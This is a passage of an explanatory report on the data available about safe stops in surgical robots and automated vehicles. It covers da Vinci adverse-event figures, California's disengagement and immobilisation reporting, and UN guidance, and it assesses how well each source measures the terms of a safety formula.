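Surgical robots provide a large set of field data on safe stops. The most widely used one, the da Vinci, reproduces a surgeon's hand movements with small instruments inside the patient, so it is not autonomous. But it monitors itself and enters a safety state if it detects a problem it cannot resolve. The team can clear a recoverable error by restarting the system. After a non-recoverable error, they have to stop using the robot and usually either convert to conventional surgery or postpone the operation.

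Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, studied reports in MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of suspected problems with medical devices. They wrote software to extract the type of fault, the harm and the team's response from the free text of each report, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 10,624 events from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations.

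Teams interrupted the operation in 1,104 events, or 10.4% of the total. They restarted the system in 3.1% of all events, converted the operation in 7.3% and rescheduled it in 2.5%. These shares overlap because a team might restart the robot, see the error return and then convert the operation. The response varied greatly with the malfunction.

| Malfunction | Reports | System restarted | Operation converted | Operation rescheduled | Classed as an injury |
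|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 43% | 62% | 25% | 23 |
| Video problem | 275 | 19% | 53% | 34% | 18 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip cover | 1,111 | 0.2% | 2% | 0% | 193 |
| Broken piece falling into the patient | 1,557 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.3% | 119 |

Reporters classed about 4% of system errors as injuries, compared with 17% of cases of arcing or damaged tip covers. Detection coverage may explain the difference, because a system error means the robot has detected a problem and stopped, while a damaged tip cover may burn tissue without triggering an alarm. The difference could also reflect what people choose to report, so it is suggestive evidence at best.

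The handover to a surgeon can also fail. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic component failed and the robot went into a non-recoverable safety state before the surgery was finished. The surgeon operated the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide that held the surgical space open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute this to several causes, including inadequate training and troubleshooting procedures.

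These data cannot provide a value for s because nobody had to report every successful stop. The records of failures are also incomplete. The database implies a malfunction in 0.46% of operations, while studies by individual hospitals found an average of 3%. The gap is wider for conversions. The 780 in the database amount to about 45 per 100,000 operations, but the hospitals converted an average of 900 per 100,000 because of equipment failures, 20 times as many. Those hospitals may not have been typical, but the comparison shows that treating the database as a complete count would be misleading.

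Reporting practices also changed. Reported events rose from an average of 550 per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011 to about 1,000 in 2013. In 2012 the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instruments, and in 2013 publicity about the robots' safety grew. Injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards, so the robots had probably not become twice as dangerous.

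Newer data are narrower in scope. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) examined reports from 2017 to 2021 on hip-replacement robots and found 546 events, of which 304 (55.7%) were hardware failures during surgery. Those robots do a different job from the da Vinci, so the figure does not show whether the da Vinci's safe stops have improved. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a more recent review, still describes the data from 2000 to 2013 as the most comprehensive.

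### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report every disengagement, meaning each time the system switched off after detecting a failure or safety required the test driver to take over. Journalists and researchers often used disengagements per mile to measure reliability.

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) analysed the disengagement reports from December 2017 to November 2019. Over that period, Waymo and Cruise each drove more than a million miles and had about one disengagement per 10,000 miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the lowest rate of any manufacturer in 2019 as 76 disengagements per million miles, or one per 13,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is about one every 530 hours.

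This rate cannot stand in for λ or μ because it mixes several kinds of event. The system may have detected a real fault, the driver may have caught a fault that the system missed, or the driver may have intervened when nothing was wrong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that the rate can fall because drivers come to trust the car, even if the system hasn't changed. The rate can also change if the company alters the threshold at which the system switches off.

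Suppose a car has ten dangerous faults in 100,000 miles and detects eight of them. A cautious driver catches the other two and takes over unnecessarily 40 times, for a total of 50 disengagements. A more trusting driver catches only one of the two missed faults and takes over unnecessarily five times, for a total of 14. The second driver's record looks more than three times as good, although the car is the same and one fault went uncorrected.

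Studies of the reports have reached conflicting conclusions. According to a review in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), one analysis found a strong correlation between miles driven autonomously and accidents. A later survey found that automatic disengagements tend to decrease as companies gain miles and experience, while drivers continue to take over at a high rate. The review attributes that high rate to a lack of trust in the technology. Drivers could equally have been catching problems the system missed, and the reports contain too little detail to show which explanation is right.

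*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched disengagements from 2015 to 2019 with crash reports. Of the 41 disengagements that occurred in crashes, none was due to a problem with the vehicle's perception, hardware or software. A trained driver was there to prevent crashes, so this result doesn't show how often system failures would lead to crashes without one. Some of the 41 were missing from the companies' annual disengagement reports. California did not require standard terms for the causes, so researchers had to create their own categories. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) adds that most reports allow only a limited reconstruction of what happened.

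The latest annual reports cover more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025. The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that it did not design them for comparing companies. The reports also exclude vehicles operating under deployment permits, which commercial robotaxis need, so they are least informative about the cars that carry the most passengers.

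### What the new reports will miss

California stopped requiring disengagement reports in April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report particular events instead, which match the terms of the formula more closely, though still incompletely.

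| Term | Data needed to estimate it | What California now collects |
|---|---|---|
| λ, fault rate | Every dangerous fault and the hours driven | System failures after which a test driver took over, and miles driven |
| c, detection coverage | Faults that the system missed as well as those it detected | No direct measure |
| s, success of the safe response | Every attempt and its outcome | Immobilisations, which are some of the failures |
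| μ, rate of spurious stops | Every unnecessary stop | Some hard braking, during testing only |
| h, harm per spurious stop | Crashes and delays that followed such stops | Crashes, and whether an immobilised car blocked emergency services |

The reports on immobilisation are the most useful addition. Until now, according to the California State Assembly, the DMV learned of such incidents only from social media and news reports. Companies must now state how long the car was stopped, what they tried before someone moved it, and whether several of their cars stopped at the same time. Information on simultaneous stops should help the DMV identify common-cause failures.

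However, the definition is narrow. A driverless car counts as immobilised only if it stops in an active traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, either in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then drives off on a remote assistant's advice does not count. Of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo counted during the San Francisco blackout, only about 4% could have qualified. A car that detects a fault and parks safely does not count either, so the DMV cannot compare failed responses with successful ones. Spacecraft operators can make that comparison because they record each safe-mode entry, even if nothing goes wrong afterwards.

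Reports of braking have similar limits. Braking counts only if the car decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. This excludes gentler unnecessary stops and all stops on slower city streets. Commercial robotaxis are exempt, although they are the vehicles most likely to surprise large numbers of other drivers.

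The UN rules require manufacturers to report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed to reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that this does not cover a vehicle that stops in an unsafe place, or one that comes into conflict with other traffic on the way there. A car that stops just beyond a blind bend could therefore count as a success.

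Experts revised the draft guidance in July. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they removed the text on the chosen stopping place and added a situation in which the vehicle does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. This makes the manufacturer's safety case the standard. If it allows a stop in a fast lane, the stop can comply and still endanger people. The experts agreed to consider later what to do when the stopping place may have contributed to a collision. The group responsible for the next phase has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments, so this gap could last for years.

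Other parts of the guidance are more helpful. Under a proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, reportable failures would include a loss of redundancy that affects the ability to drive. Regulators could then learn that a backup had failed before a car needed it. GlobalAutoRegs also lists an interrupted remote interaction as an example of a communication problem to report. But it notes that the experts chose not to give guidance on reporting cases in which a vehicle needed remote help to get through a situation. Manufacturers may therefore count such cases differently, which would make it hard to compare how often their vehicles need remote help.

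Regulators could also collect data on near misses, which are more common than crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of two near-miss measures on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Someone using the distance to the vehicle ahead to tell a crash from a stretch of normal driving would be right about 88% of the time, and someone using the time left before a collision would be right about 83% of the time. Regulators could use either measure to check whether drivers often brake late behind stopped robotaxis.
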